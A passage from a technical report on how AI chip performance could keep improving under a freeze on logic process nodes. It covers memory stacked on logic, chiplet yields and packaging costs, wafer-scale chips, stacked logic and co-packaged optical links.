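Ma and Patterson describe a more modest alternative, putting some arithmetic into the base die of an HBM stack. The bandwidth is the same as ordinary HBM's, but the data travel a shorter distance, so moving them takes a half to a third of the power.

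Most of the recent work exists only as designs and simulations. Some designs use old logic nodes, including one with two memory dies on a 28 nm logic die, so a node freeze would hardly affect them. *Tasa* (2025), which simulates an accelerator with memory on top of its logic, cites stacking as part of Nvidia's vision for future chips. Epoch AI lists 20-layer HBM stacks as on the roadmap and memory directly on logic as a longer-term plan.

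### Heat

A DRAM cell stores each bit as a small electric charge that leaks away, so the memory has to read and rewrite every cell many times a second to preserve its data. Heat makes the charge leak faster, so hot memory must refresh more often, which takes time and power and produces still more heat. According to the FMS slides, DRAM starts to degrade at around 85°C.

The Belgian research institute imec simulated a graphics processor with four 12-layer HBM stacks on top of it and cooling above the stacks. Silicon Semiconductor's *Imec mitigates thermal bottleneck in 3D HBM-on-GPU architectures* (2025) reports that the processor peaked at 141.7°C during AI training, compared with 69.1°C when the memory was in its usual place beside the processor, with the same cooling.

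Imec then removed the base dies, merged memory stacks, cooled the package from both sides and halved the processor's clock speed, which together brought the peak down to 70.8°C. Halving the clock lowered the peak from 120°C to just under 100°C, imec's target for the memory, and slowed training by 28%. Fully compute-bound work would have taken twice as long, so memory must have been limiting much of this workload. Imec still found higher throughput per unit of package area than in the conventional layout. It gave no figure for throughput per dollar, which would also depend on the yield of a package that is much harder to assemble.

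*DeepStack* (2026), a tool for choosing among such designs, gives more hopeful results. It excludes any design that would overheat, and the fastest remaining designs produce less than 0.8 watts per square millimetre. A B300, with its two large dies, produces about 0.7, so the stacked designs would not have to produce much less heat per unit area than today's chips. But heat escapes less easily from a stack, and this result also comes from a model.

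Lower clock speeds suit decode better than training. Ma and Patterson suggest running the logic slowly and at low voltage, because decode needs little arithmetic for each byte read from memory. A company could build bonded chips for decode first and keep using conventional chips for training.

### Does a freeze on logic nodes cover memory?

Memory makers have their own series of nodes, whose names are not on the same scale as those of logic nodes. Samsung makes the memory dies of its HBM4 on its "10 nm class" 1c process and aims to start mass production on its successor, 1d, in late 2027, according to Wccftech. A rule against anything finer than 7 nm would appear to permit every DRAM process in use, but a 28 nm limit would forbid all modern DRAM unless it applied only to logic.

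A freeze on transistor density strict enough to stop 3 nm logic would also outlaw memory that has been in ordinary computers for years. Each DRAM cell contains one transistor, so SK Hynix's DDR4 has at least 296 million transistors per square millimetre, more than the 224 million of TSMC's 3 nm logic.

A freeze limited to logic would still affect one part of HBM, the base die. Wccftech reports that Samsung makes its HBM4 base die on a 4 nm logic process, which a freeze at 5 or 7 nm would prohibit. It is unclear how much speed Samsung would lose by using an older process. The loss could grow as base dies take on more work. Epoch AI reports that Nvidia is developing base dies that take over some of the processor's memory control, and that Nvidia claims 30% more bandwidth than HBM4E, the next version of HBM, along with 15% lower memory power and 25% more room for arithmetic on the processor.

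### If memory nodes were frozen too

A broader rule could also freeze memory nodes. This would interrupt growth in DRAM capacity, which has already slowed. Ma and Patterson note that DRAM die capacity used to quadruple every three to six years, but quadrupling from the 8-gigabit dies of 2014 will take more than ten years, which means growth of less than 15% a year.

The table of HBM generations suggests what progress would still be possible under a freeze. From the first HBM to HBM4, the maximum capacity of a stack rose 16-fold, with a factor of 4 from larger capacity per die and a factor of 4 from more layers. Bandwidth also rose 16-fold, with a factor of 8 from faster connections and a factor of 2 from a wider interface. Better memory processes probably helped speed up the connections, but neither the wider interface nor the extra layers needed smaller cells.

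With memory nodes frozen, manufacturers could still add connections, stacks and layers, and bond memory to logic. The freeze would hurt capacity per dollar most. A 16-layer stack contains twice as much DRAM as an 8-layer one but costs at least twice as much to make, so taller stacks do not make a gigabyte cheaper. The price per gigabyte could still fall if yields improved, margins shrank or the present shortage ended.

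Flash memory, the kind that stores files in phones, could relieve some of the pressure on capacity. Ma and Patterson compare a proposed stack of high-bandwidth flash with one of HBM4:

| | High-bandwidth flash | HBM4 |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 512 GB | 48 GB |
| Read bandwidth | 1.6 TB/s | 1.6 TB/s |
| Power | up to 80 W | 40 W |
| Delay before data arrive | microseconds | 10 to 100 nanoseconds |
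| Tolerance for rewriting | low | high |

Flash could hold a model's weights, which do not change until the operator installs a new model, leaving room in HBM for more users' KV caches. Flash could not hold the caches, which grow with every token, because it wears out with repeated writing. Flash capacity still doubles every three years.

DRAM makers also have ways to increase density that a limit on feature size would not prevent. SemiAnalysis' *The Memory Wall* describes two future designs. 4F² DRAM would rearrange the memory cell to cover an area of four squares, each as wide as the smallest printable feature, compared with about six for today's cells. This would fit about 50% more cells into the same space without printing anything smaller. 3D DRAM would have several layers of cells within a single die, as flash memory already does.

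## Chiplets and stacked logic

Training and prefill are mostly limited by arithmetic throughput, so better memory helps them little. Even with the transistor fixed, a chipmaker can raise that throughput by putting more logic dies in each package, either side by side or stacked.

This raises performance per package, but not necessarily performance per dollar. A package with twice the logic dies and memory can do twice the work, but it costs about twice as much to make. The cost per unit of work falls only if working silicon gets cheaper, less of it goes to waste, or the chip makes better use of its other expensive parts.

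### Small dies and yield

Cutting a wafer into smaller dies reduces waste, because a defect then ruins less silicon. Under the yield formula Y = e^(−D × A), where D is defect density and A is die area, a density of 0.1 defects per square centimetre gives a yield of 45% for an 800 mm² die (e^−0.8) and 82% for a 200 mm² die (e^−0.2). The smaller dies provide about 1.8 times as much working silicon per wafer.

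| Defects per cm² | Yield at 800 mm² | Yield at 200 mm² | Gain in working silicon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 37% | 20× |
| 0.1 | 45% | 82% | 1.8× |
| 0.05 | 67% | 90% | 1.35× |

Splitting dies saves less as a process matures, so the savings would shrink the longer a node freeze lasted. Epoch AI's assumption that 60% of the B200's logic dies work already implies only about 0.06 defects per square centimetre.

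The formula also treats every defect as fatal. Designers often include spare cores and switch off the faulty ones, so they can sell many large dies that the formula counts as scrap.

### What splitting a die costs

Chiplets need extra circuits to communicate with one another, and every additional die is another part that can fail during assembly. Feng and Ma (2022), in *Chiplet Actuary*, built a cost model that includes both. It reserves 10% of each chiplet's area for links and calculates the value of good dies lost in failed packages as

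loss = cost of the good dies × (1 ÷ (pⁿ × q) − 1),

where p is the chance of attaching one die successfully, n is the number of dies, and q is the chance of attaching the interposer to the base of the package.

In one cost model, defects account for more than half the manufacturing cost of a single 800 mm² die at 5 nm, so splitting it into chiplets saves money. At 14 nm, a more mature process, better yield saves up to 35%, but the links between chiplets and the packaging add more than 25% on a standard substrate and more than 50% on an interposer. Most of the benefit comes from the first few splits. Going from three chiplets to five reduces the cost of defects by less than 10%, even at 5 nm.

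Production volume matters too, because every new chiplet design needs its own set of masks, the patterned plates that a lithography machine projects onto the wafer. Feng and Ma find that a split 5 nm chip breaks even at about two million units, which is fewer than Nvidia sells but more than many smaller companies do.

*CATCH* (Graening, Talukdar and colleagues, 2025) looked for the cheapest way to divide an 800 mm² processor. The cheapest division was nine dies of 88 mm² at 3 nm and four dies of 200 mm², the fewest it tried, at 40 nm. It assumed 0.5 defects per square centimetre, with about 70% of a 3 nm die vulnerable to them. That is more than five times the rate implied for the B200, so the best chiplets on a mature node are probably larger.

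The B200 illustrates how little money chiplets may still save. Suppose Nvidia replaced each of its two logic dies with four chiplets of 220 mm², including the area for links. A wafer would hold roughly 275 chiplets and 87% would work, so the eight in each package would cost about $570, compared with $890 for the two current dies. But each package would have six more dies to attach. If each attachment succeeded 99% of the time, the extra failures would reduce the saving to about $125, or 2% of the chip's production cost, and at 98.5% there would be no saving. The chiplets would at least not need a new interposer, because the B200 already has one for its memory.

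Better design tools could find larger savings. In *NOP GENERATOR*, Zhang and Shen (2026) let a program choose the chiplets, their process nodes and the packaging for seven systems modelled on commercial products. At a volume of one million units, the program's designs cost 26.9% less on average than the human designs. However, both costs are estimates from a model, and the original designers also had to consider performance and deadlines.

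### Interposers, bridges and larger packages

A silicon interposer provides dense wiring under the whole package, but a large one is expensive. It exceeds the reticle limit, so the factory has to join several exposures, and big rectangles waste much of a round wafer. A silicon bridge is a small piece of silicon embedded in cheaper organic material, with dense wiring only where two dies meet. TSMC's CoWoS family includes both types, and Blackwell uses the version with bridges. Intel's competing EMIB also uses bridges.

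TSMC measures package size in reticles, counting the area under both logic and memory. The plans below come from TSMC (2026), an earlier announcement by TSMC, and Chang and Chao's *TSMC touts advanced packaging, 2nm progress at tech symposium* (2026).

| Year of production | Largest CoWoS package | Memory stacks |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5.5 reticles | – |
| 2027 | 9.5 reticles | 12 or more |
| 2028 | 14 reticles | 20 |
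| 2029 | more than 14 reticles | 24 |

The 14-reticle package should hold about ten large compute dies, five times as many as the B200. At the B200's prices, the cost of logic and memory per compute die would fall from about $1,900 to $1,170. That saving comes entirely from having two memory stacks per die instead of four, so memory-bound work such as decode would not benefit. The larger package also lets ten dies exchange data over short wires instead of a slower network between packages, so they spend less time waiting and achieve more performance per dollar.

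A failure in a large package also destroys more good parts. If each added part carries the same risk of ruining the package, a process that loses 20% of ten-part packages would lose about half of thirty-part packages. A process that loses 2% of ten-part packages would lose about 6% of thirty-part ones.

TSMC appears to be close to the lower figure. Chang and Chao report that its 5.5-reticle packages have a yield above 98%, while Intel has reportedly reached about 90% with its latest bridge technology. If 98% counts every cause of failure, raising the B200's packaging yield from 80% to that level would be a one-time improvement that cuts the loss per chip from about $950 to $80 and the production cost by about 14%.

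Very large packages tend to warp because their materials expand by different amounts when heated. In 2026, Intel showed a test package 240 mm square, about 67 reticles in area. Ahmad, DC and colleagues saw that the sample was severely warped (*EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects*, 2026).

### Mixing process nodes

The dies in a package can come from different process nodes. AMD's MI455X has 12 logic chiplets made at 2 nm and 3 nm, with 320 billion transistors in total, according to ServeTheHome's *AMD’s EPYC Venice, Instinct MI455X, & Helios Hardware On Display*. Heise expects that AMD makes the compute dies at 2 nm and the communication dies at 3 nm, because communication circuits shrink less.

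Using an older node for part of the chip saves little money directly. Graening and colleagues put the cost of silicon at $0.25 per square millimetre at 5 nm and $0.056 at 12 nm. Moving 200 mm² of circuits from 5 nm to 12 nm would save about $40 if they took up no more space.

The space the move frees on the main die is more valuable. Ahmad and colleagues estimate that circuits for HBM occupy about 16% of Nvidia's Rubin die. The chip designer Marvell says that moving much of their work into the memory's base die can shrink such circuits by about 60%, which would free roughly a tenth of Rubin's die for arithmetic. Under a node freeze, designers could use the best permitted node almost entirely for arithmetic and put other circuits on older nodes.

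### Wafer-scale chips

Cerebras, an American chipmaker, makes one chip from almost an entire wafer instead of splitting the design into chiplets. Its WSE-3 measures 46,225 mm² and has 900,000 cores, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, a chip that size would have about 46 defects, and the chance of it having none would be around one in 10^20.

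Cerebras therefore designs the chip to work with defects. Each core covers about 0.05 mm², so 46 defects would disable about 0.005% of the cores, and the wiring can route data around them. *A Comparison of the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Integration Technology with Nvidia GPU-based Systems* (2025) estimates that the WSE-3's cores tolerate defects 164 times better than the H100's, and that the WSE-3's yield should be similar to that of ordinary large dies.

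The WSE-3 is a 5 nm chip, so one can compare it with the roughly 19 B200s made from one wafer of the same class.

| | One WSE-3 | 19 B200s |
|---|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit speed, with sparsity (10^15 operations/s) | 125 | about 86 |
| Memory | 44 GB | about 3,600 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 21,000 TB/s | about 150 TB/s |

The wafer-scale chip has about 45% more peak speed, so leaving a wafer uncut increases its arithmetic capacity only modestly. The chip's main advantage is bandwidth, because it keeps data in SRAM beside the cores. It also needs none of the HBM that costs about $55,000 for the 19 packages, but it holds so little data that a model with 70 billion 8-bit weights would need two wafers for the weights alone.

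OpenAI agreed in January 2026 to buy 750 megawatts of Cerebras capacity through 2028 for more than $10 billion, mainly for fast inference. TSMC plans a 40-reticle system the size of a wafer for 2029.

### Stacking logic on logic

Stacking puts more logic in the same area, but the layers need very dense connections to work as one circuit. Halving the pitch, which is the distance between the centres of neighbouring connections, allows four times as many connections in the same area. The figures below come from Ahmad and colleagues and from *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?* (He, 2026).

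| Type of connection | Pitch | Connections per mm² |
|---|---|---|
| Solder bumps on an Intel server processor | 45 µm | about 490 |
| Solder bumps in Intel's tests | 25 µm | 1,600 |
| Hybrid bonds in some advanced commercial chips | about 10 µm | 10,000 |
| Hybrid bonds in Huawei's 2026 phone chip | 1.5 µm | about 440,000 |
| Hybrid bonds in a demonstration by equipment makers | 0.45 µm | about 4.9 million |

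Solder bumps become unreliable below a pitch of about 25 µm because each contains so little solder. A 10 µm pitch is fine enough to stack a compute die on a cache or communication die. Splitting a single circuit between two layers, as Huawei does with LogicFolding, requires a pitch close to that of the chip's own wiring. Huawei's He gives 0.72 µm as the typical pitch of the top layer of wires. If the bonds are much farther apart, signals have to travel sideways to reach them, which adds wire that stacking is meant to remove.

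Shorter wires save energy because the chip has to charge and discharge them whenever a signal changes. The power this takes is

P = α × C × V² × f,

where α is the share of circuits that switch in each cycle, C is the capacitance (which grows with wire length), V is the voltage and f is the clock speed. Dividing a square die into two layers shortens its sides by a factor of √2, so wires that cross the whole die become about 29% shorter. *TensorPool* (2026), a design for a two-layer AI processor, achieves a reduction of 20% in its longest-range wiring.

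Since electricity is a small part of the cost, lower power matters mainly as a way to run the chip faster without overheating.

### The yield of a stack

A two-die stack works only if both dies work. Epoch AI gives the example of a process that yields 70% on a 137 mm² phone chip. The same defect density yields only 12% on an 800 mm² die. If the manufacturer stacks dies without testing them first, the stack's yield is the square of the single-die yield, which is 49% for the small dies and about 1% for the large ones.

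Testing dies before bonding them avoids squaring the yield. A manufacturer that bonds only working dies needs to make about 16 large dies for each good pair, compared with about 130 without testing. Bonding can still fail, for instance when a speck of dust keeps the two rigid surfaces apart.

The tests must catch most of the bad dies. If 60% of dies work and the test catches 95% of the bad ones, about 3% of the dies that pass are faulty, and about 6% of pairs made from them contain at least one faulty die. If the test caught only half of the bad dies, 44% of pairs would be faulty. In a simulated stack of 16 dies, Graening and colleagues found that more thorough testing reduced waste, particularly when the manufacturer checked the stack before adding each die.

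Choosing tested dies makes the finest connections harder to form, though, because the manufacturer has to place each die separately, with an accuracy of around a micrometre according to He. Bonding two whole wafers is more accurate, but it joins each die to whichever one lies opposite, even if that one is defective. Spare cores can reduce the resulting waste.

For AI chips made on a mature node, even blind bonding might be worthwhile. The table shows a B200 with a second layer of logic and unchanged memory. It assumes that bonding is free and never fails, and that both layers run at full speed.

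| Logic in a B200 | Cost of logic | Production cost of the chip | Peak performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | $890 | $6,400 | 1.0× |
| Two layers, tested dies | $1,770 | $7,500 | 1.7× |
| Two layers, untested dies | $2,950 | $9,000 | 1.4× |

Stacking tested dies gives the same gain as a finer node that doubled both the speed and the price of the logic. This gain applies only to compute-bound work and optimistically assumes that both layers run at full speed. A finer node usually reduces the energy per operation, whereas a second layer at full speed roughly doubles the heat.

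### Heat and power delivery

Cooling usually reaches a stack from one side, so heat from the far layer has to pass through the near one. *A Review of Multiscale Thermal Modeling in Heterogeneous 3D ICs* (Barua, Udoy and Aziz, 2026) identifies overlapping hot spots as the main problem. When one busy circuit lies above another, their heat adds up. The reviewed studies found that simply folding a fast processor into layers makes it hotter, but that careful placement of its circuits can greatly reduce the temperature increase.

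The temperature difference between the layers may be modest. Suppose the far layer produces 0.7 watts per square millimetre, like a B300, and 10 micrometres of wiring and bonding material separate the layers and conduct heat about as well as glass. The far layer would be around 7°C hotter than the near one. Hybrid bonds should help because they conduct heat better than solder, though *Thermal and Acoustic Measurements of Hybrid Bonding Stacks* (2026) warns that heat can cross them less easily as the copper pads shrink.

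The harder task is to remove twice as much heat through the same area. Data centres usually cool AI chips with a cold plate, a metal block with liquid running through it. TSMC has instead run water directly over the silicon. Nenni (2025) reports in *Breaking the Thermal Wall* that a test package of 3.3 reticles handled more than 2.6 kilowatts this way. Ahmad and colleagues describe the 2026 version, which has tiny pillars on the back of the dies and removed 5.3 kilowatts from a package of the same size. Conventional cold plates removed 1.9 to 3.0 kilowatts, at lower flow rates.

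In the newer test, the heated area produced more than 3 watts per square millimetre, over twice what two layers of B300 logic would. That suggests direct cooling could handle the total heat of such a stack. But the test used only one layer of heaters, so it did not measure how hot a buried layer would get.

Microsoft has tested a similar method on a working Nvidia GH200, with channels cut into the silicon. Ahmad and colleagues report that the processor's resistance to heat flow fell by 51% to 60%. Over six months, Microsoft recorded nine possible blockages in about 4,370 observations.

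Stacking also increases the current that must pass through a given area. A chip that draws 1,400 watts at 0.7 volts needs 2,000 amperes, and a second identical layer would double that. Current for the far layer has to pass through vertical connections in the other die, which take up room that could hold transistors. *Network Design for Wafer-Scale Systems with Wafer-on-Wafer Hybrid Bonding* (2026) calls bonding two entire wafers of graphics processors technically feasible today, but lists power and heat as major challenges. Its simpler design uses the second wafer only for wiring.

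### Products with stacked logic

Most stacked AI chips avoid the worst of these problems by putting only one hot layer in each stack. AMD's MI300X has eight compute dies on top of four base dies, which handle communication. Communication usually produces less heat than arithmetic. The newer MI455X probably has eight compute dies on two base dies, according to Chips and Cheese's *CES 2026*.

Chips that stack two layers of heavy computation are still rare. Huawei's 2026 phone chip does this, but a phone chip uses only around 10 watts. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to stack dies in its Feynman generation in 2028, and TSMC plans to offer stacks of two dies made on its 1.4 nm process in 2029. Stacking does not require a finer node, since Huawei's chip already uses hybrid bonding with much older transistors.

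Going beyond two layers looks harder for logic than for memory. Memory repeats the same simple pattern in every layer, but logic needs irregular wiring between its transistors and produces more heat. *Breaking the Myth of Four-Tier Stacked Transistors for Logic* (2026) studies a related technique that builds four tiers of transistors within a single die. It concludes that the extra tiers help only if designers solve the manufacturing, wiring and layout problems together.

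## Optical links between chips

The largest models run on many packages that constantly exchange results, and this remains true however much logic and memory fit into each one. Faster links between packages raise achieved performance, without adding arithmetic capacity, by cutting the time chips spend waiting for one another. They also let many weak chips share one task. Under a node freeze, larger tasks would need more chips, so the links would matter more.

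### How waiting limits the gain from more chips

Many large models are mixtures of experts. Their layers contain many small networks, called experts, and the model sends each token to only a few of them. When the experts are on different chips, the tokens have to travel between chips. *Accelerating Frontier MoE Training with 3D Integrated Optics* (Bernadskiy, Carson and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that this traffic can take 47% of the time a model needs to turn an input into an output. The finding was for links of 7.2 terabits per second, the speed of Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

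Suppose a job takes 100 hours, of which 47 go to communication. More chips divide the arithmetic between them, but in some common ways of splitting a model, each chip still has to send about as much data as before. If communication takes a share c of the original time and the number of chips rises n-fold, then

speed-up = 1 ÷ (c + (1 − c)/n).

| Change | Arithmetic | Communication | Speed-up | Work per dollar spent on chips |
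|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53 h | 47 h | 1.0× | 1.0× |
| Twice the chips | 26.5 h | 47 h | 1.4× | 0.7× |
| Ten times the chips | 5.3 h | 47 h | 1.9× | 0.2× |
| Links twice as fast | 53 h | 23.5 h | 1.3× | 1.3× |
| Twice the chips and links twice as fast | 26.5 h | 23.5 h | 2.0× | 1.0× |

With these links, the job could run at most 2.1 times as fast, however many chips were used. Real programs do better than the figures in the table because they can do some arithmetic while data are in transit.

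### Why copper loses reach

An electrical signal weakens as it travels along a wire, and it weakens more at high frequencies because the current concentrates near the surface of the metal and the insulation absorbs more energy. A wire that carries data faster therefore has to be shorter. Bernadskiy and colleagues put the reach of an unpowered copper cable at about 1 metre at 224 gigabits per second, and expect only tens of centimetres at 448. *Co-Packaged Optics (CPO) Book* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2026) gives a maximum of two metres at about 200 gigabits per second.

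This is why Nvidia packs 72 processors into one rack. *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter* (Kohli and Teissier, 2026) reports that the rack contains more than 5,000 copper cables totalling 3.2 kilometres, with little room for more. For its Rubin generation, Nvidia doubled the bandwidth without faster signals by sending data both ways along each wire at once, but it can't double the bandwidth that way again.

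### How an optical link works

An optical link starts with a laser, which produces a steady beam. A modulator writes the data onto the beam by changing its brightness. One type is the microring, a tiny loop of silicon that removes light from the beam at the wavelength the chip tunes it to. Fast links usually use four brightness levels, so each pulse carries two bits. The light travels along a glass fibre to a detector, which turns it into an electric current, and an amplifier makes the current strong enough for the receiving chip. Ordinary transistors still do the arithmetic, as the light only carries the data.

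Fibre loses less than 7% of the light per kilometre, so distance inside a data centre hardly matters. A fibre can also transmit several colours at once, each carrying its own data. Nvidia has demonstrated eight colours at 32 gigabits per second each, for a total of 256 gigabits per second.

Most of the signal loss occurs before the signal reaches the fibre. Data centres normally use pluggable modules, which contain the laser, modulator and detector and slot into the front of a switch, the device that passes data between chips. The electrical signal crosses 15 to 30 centimetres of copper to reach the module. NVIDIA's *Scaling AI Factories with Co-Packaged Optics for Better Power Efficiency* puts the loss at up to 22 decibels, enough to leave less than 1% of the signal's power. The module therefore needs a signal processor to repair the data, and that processor can use about half of the module's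 electricity.

Co-packaged optics puts the modulator and detector in the same package as the switch chip or processor. This shortens the electrical path to millimetres, so about 40% of the signal's power gets through and no separate processor is needed to repair the signal. The laser usually stays outside the package in a replaceable unit because it is the part most likely to fail.

### Energy, cost and failures

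The energy figures below come from Kohli and Teissier and from Bernadskiy and colleagues, and include the energy used by the circuits that drive the link. The costs and failure rates come from Patel and colleagues, who report tests by Meta.

| Type of link | Reach | Energy per bit | Cost per 1.6 Tb/s, at one end | Hours between failures, per 400 Gb/s port |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper cable | 1 to 2 m | about 5 pJ | lowest | – |
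| Pluggable module | hundreds of metres | 13.5 to 21 pJ | about $1,000 | 0.5 to 1 million |
| Pluggable module without a signal processor | hundreds of metres | 10 to 13 pJ | – | – |
| Co-packaged optics | hundreds of metres or more | 8 to 12 pJ | about $500 to make | 2.6 million |

Both estimates for co-packaged optics put the optical parts at about 7 picojoules per bit, but one puts the electrical circuits that feed them at about 1 picojoule per bit and the other at 5. Meta's measurements support the figure for the optics: its co-packaged parts drew 5.4 watts at 800 gigabits per second, or 7 picojoules per bit. Its pluggable modules drew about 15 watts at the same rate, or 19 picojoules per bit.

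Energy per bit matters most inside a scale-up domain, where chips exchange the most data. A Rubin chip can send 1.8 terabytes, or 14.4 terabits, per second to the other chips in its rack. The power this takes is

power = bits per second × energy per bit.

At 15 picojoules per bit, each chip's links would use 14.4 × 10^12 × 15 × 10^−12 = 216 watts. At 5 picojoules, roughly what copper needs, they would use 72 watts. The extra 144 watts would add only about $500 to the cost of electricity per chip over four years, but the rack also has to supply that power and remove the heat. Nvidia calculated in 2024 that pluggable modules would have used 20 of the 120 kilowatts available to a Blackwell rack.

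Designers may get below copper's 5 picojoules by using many slow optical channels instead of a few fast ones, since slow signals need less correction. Kohli and Teissier estimate 0.75 picojoules for arrays of small lasers running at 32 gigabits per second each. Bernadskiy and colleagues at the optics company Lightmatter give 4.3 picojoules for the company's design, which puts the optics directly under the processor. The first figure is a projection and the second combines results from separate components, so neither was measured on a complete system.

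Cheaper optical parts may not make a co-packaged switch cheaper for the buyer. Patel and colleagues estimate that the optical parts of one co-packaged Nvidia switch cost $35,000 to $40,000 to make, while pluggable modules for the same bandwidth cost $72,000. But if Nvidia adds a 60% gross margin, the buyer would pay $80,000 to $90,000 for the optical parts. Customers can make the many makers of pluggable modules compete on price, but they lose that advantage when the optics come with the switch.

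Link failures can cost more than the hardware, because one broken link may stall a training run on thousands of chips. At Meta's failure rates, a cluster with 100,000 ports would have a failure every 5 to 10 hours with pluggable modules and every 26 hours with co-packaged optics. This is about a three- to fivefold improvement, compared with the tenfold gain Nvidia advertises.

These figures come from Meta's test of only 15 switches over about 11 months. By March 2026 Meta had more than 50 million device-hours of data from a second phase, and the early results still favoured co-packaged optics, according to Converge Digest's *Optica Executive Forum* (2026). But Meta's Drew Alduino questioned whether companies should deploy the technology widely. A technician can replace a pluggable module in minutes, whereas a fault inside the package could disable the whole switch. Yi and Wilkerson (2026),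 in *3D optoelectronics and co-packaged optics*, also expect heat, packaging and repairs to decide how widely the technology spreads.

### Comparing scale-up domains

Optical links let a scale-up domain span many racks. The Nvidia and Huawei figures below come from Epoch AI, and the Google figures come from Google's published specifications.

| System | Chips | Each chip's sending speed | Links | Full speed between any pair | Status in late 2026 |
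|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia NVL72, Blackwell | 72 | 0.9 TB/s | copper | yes | shipping |
| Nvidia NVL72, Rubin | 72 | 1.8 TB/s | copper | yes | shipping |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 0.4 TB/s | optical between racks | yes | shipping |
| Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD | 8,192 | 1.0 TB/s | optical | no | due by the end of the year |
| Google Ironwood TPU | 9,216 | 0.6 TB/s | optical between racks | no | in use |

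In the first three systems, every chip can send at full speed to any other chip, even when all of them send at once. This requires enough switch capacity for all the traffic. If each chip connects directly to every switch, the network can have no more chips than each switch has ports, so 512-port switches support at most 512 chips.

Google avoids this limit with a torus, a three-dimensional grid whose opposite faces connect to each other. Each chip has direct links only to its six nearest neighbours, and data for a distant chip pass through the chips in between. Copper connects the 64 chips in a rack, and optical circuit switches connect the racks. These switches use tiny movable mirrors to direct light from one fibre into another. They never convert the light to electricity, so they need little power and work at any data rate. But moving the mirrors takes milliseconds, far too long to choose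 a new path for each message, so Google sets the paths before a job begins, or changes them to avoid a broken rack. In 2023, Google's Norman Jouppi and colleagues reported that the optical switches and other optical parts made up less than 5% of the cost of an earlier system with 4,096 chips.

The low cost comes with much less bandwidth between distant chips. Suppose the 9,216 chips form a grid of 16 × 24 × 24, divided in half across one of the longer sides, and every chip in one half sends data to the other. The halves are connected by 16 × 24 = 384 rows of chips. Each row loops back on itself, so it crosses between the halves twice, which makes 768 links. At 0.1 terabytes per second each, they carry 77 terabytes per second, shared by 4,608 chips. Each chip can send only about 17 gigabytes per second, a thirty-sixth of its nominal 0.6 terabytes per second. Nvidia's chips can each send 100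 gigabytes per second over the slower network that connects their racks.

The torus works well when each chip passes data mainly to its neighbours, which is how programs usually combine the results of a calculation split across chips. It works less well for mixture-of-experts models, because a token may have to be sent to an expert anywhere in the system.

Huawei's 8,192-chip system is laid out differently, with 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and 8 pods in the full system, but it has a similar weakness. Huawei's figure of 1 terabyte per second is the rate at which each chip can send data into the network, and traffic to a distant chip may have to share much narrower connections. Huawei has not published the bandwidth between the two halves of the system, so comparing its 8,192 chips with Nvidia's 72 is a poor guide to which system would finish a job sooner.

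### Products available by late 2026

Co-packaged optics reached customers in 2026, first in the switches that connect racks. The cloud company Lambda began using Nvidia's 144-port switch in production in June, according to the online reference page *Spectrum-X Photonics*. By November it had connected more than 10,000 Blackwell Ultra processors with these switches, in what the companies call the first large-scale deployment. Lambda reportedly measured the same throughput as with pluggable modules, delays that were 3.8% to 10.1% shorter, and a typical optics temperature of 36°C instead of 51°C (Rojas, 2026, *Lambda connects 10,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs with NVIDIA photonics switches*). The processors did not gain bandwidth, so most of the benefit should come from lower power and fewer interruptions.

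In May, Nvidia announced full production of a second line of switches, but in July it was still shipping them only to selected partners, and Broadcom was selling its own in limited numbers. TrendForce, cited in Telecompaper's *Nvidia and Broadcom ramp up CPO switch production*, named the yield of the optical parts and a shortage of packaging capacity as possible constraints. Nvidia also sells its newest switch chip in a version for pluggable modules.

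Optical connections to the processor itself are further away. Huawei's CloudMatrix already links processors in different racks optically, but with pluggable modules. In October 2026 Nvidia showed a prototype with optical parts on the same interposer as the computing chip. Photonics Online's *NVIDIA Unveils Next-Gen CPO Prototype With Optics On Silicon Interposer* describes it as research without a commercial date. Nvidia plans to join eight racks into one optical domain of 1,152 processors for its Feynman generation, expected in 2028. Chen (2026), in *Nvidia CPO roadmap positions TSMC COUPE for next AI infrastructure wave*, reports that bandwidth within each rack should by then exceed 1,000 terabytes per second, up from about 130 with Blackwell.

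A node freeze would barely affect the optical parts. The light has a wavelength of about 1,300 nanometres, so the channels that guide it have to be hundreds of nanometres wide, and old factories can make them. But the switch chips and the circuits that drive the links benefit from finer nodes.

### Cheaper networks or larger systems

Optics could raise performance per dollar by making the network cheaper or by letting more chips work closely together. The first gain is small. Patel and colleagues estimate that co-packaged switches would cut the total cost of a large Blackwell cluster by 3% and its power by 2%, because the network accounts for only 15% of the cost and 9% of the power.

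The savings rise to 7% and 4% if the operator also removes one of the network's three layers of switches. With k ports per switch and L layers, a network can connect at most

2 × (k/2)^L

processors. Two layers of 128-port switches connect 8,192 processors, and two layers of 512-port switches connect 131,072. Nvidia gets 512 ports by combining several switch chips in one box, so part of the 7% comes from the number of ports and not from co-packaging.

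Optical links could bring a bigger gain by allowing larger scale-up domains, but they cost more than copper. Connecting a Rubin chip at its full 14.4 terabits per second would take nine pluggable modules at the chip and nine at the switch, which would cost about $18,000 in total. Co-packaged parts would cost about $9,000 to make, or $22,500 to buy if the seller took a 60% margin. Morgan Stanley's estimate of $7.8 million for a Rubin rack works out at $108,000 per chip, so co-packaged optics would add 8% to 21% to the cost of each chip. For the buyer to break even, each chip would have to do that much more work.

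Bernadskiy and colleagues modelled the training of a mixture-of-experts model with 4.7 trillion weights on 32,768 processors. They compared a system that had domains of 144 processors with an optical system that had domains of 512 and more than twice the bandwidth per processor. The optical system finished 1.6 times as fast with 32 large experts and 2.7 times as fast with 256 small ones. Increasing the domain size without increasing the bandwidth made training about 1.1 times as fast with the large experts and 2.1 times as fast with the small ones.

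A 1.1-fold gain would roughly cover the cost of the optics, while a 2.1-fold gain would raise performance per dollar by 70% to 90%. Actual gains will probably be nearer the lower end, because developers can design their models to keep most traffic inside a rack wired with copper, as Nvidia's customers already do. The estimates also come from formulas, not a working cluster, and Lightmatter sells optical links.

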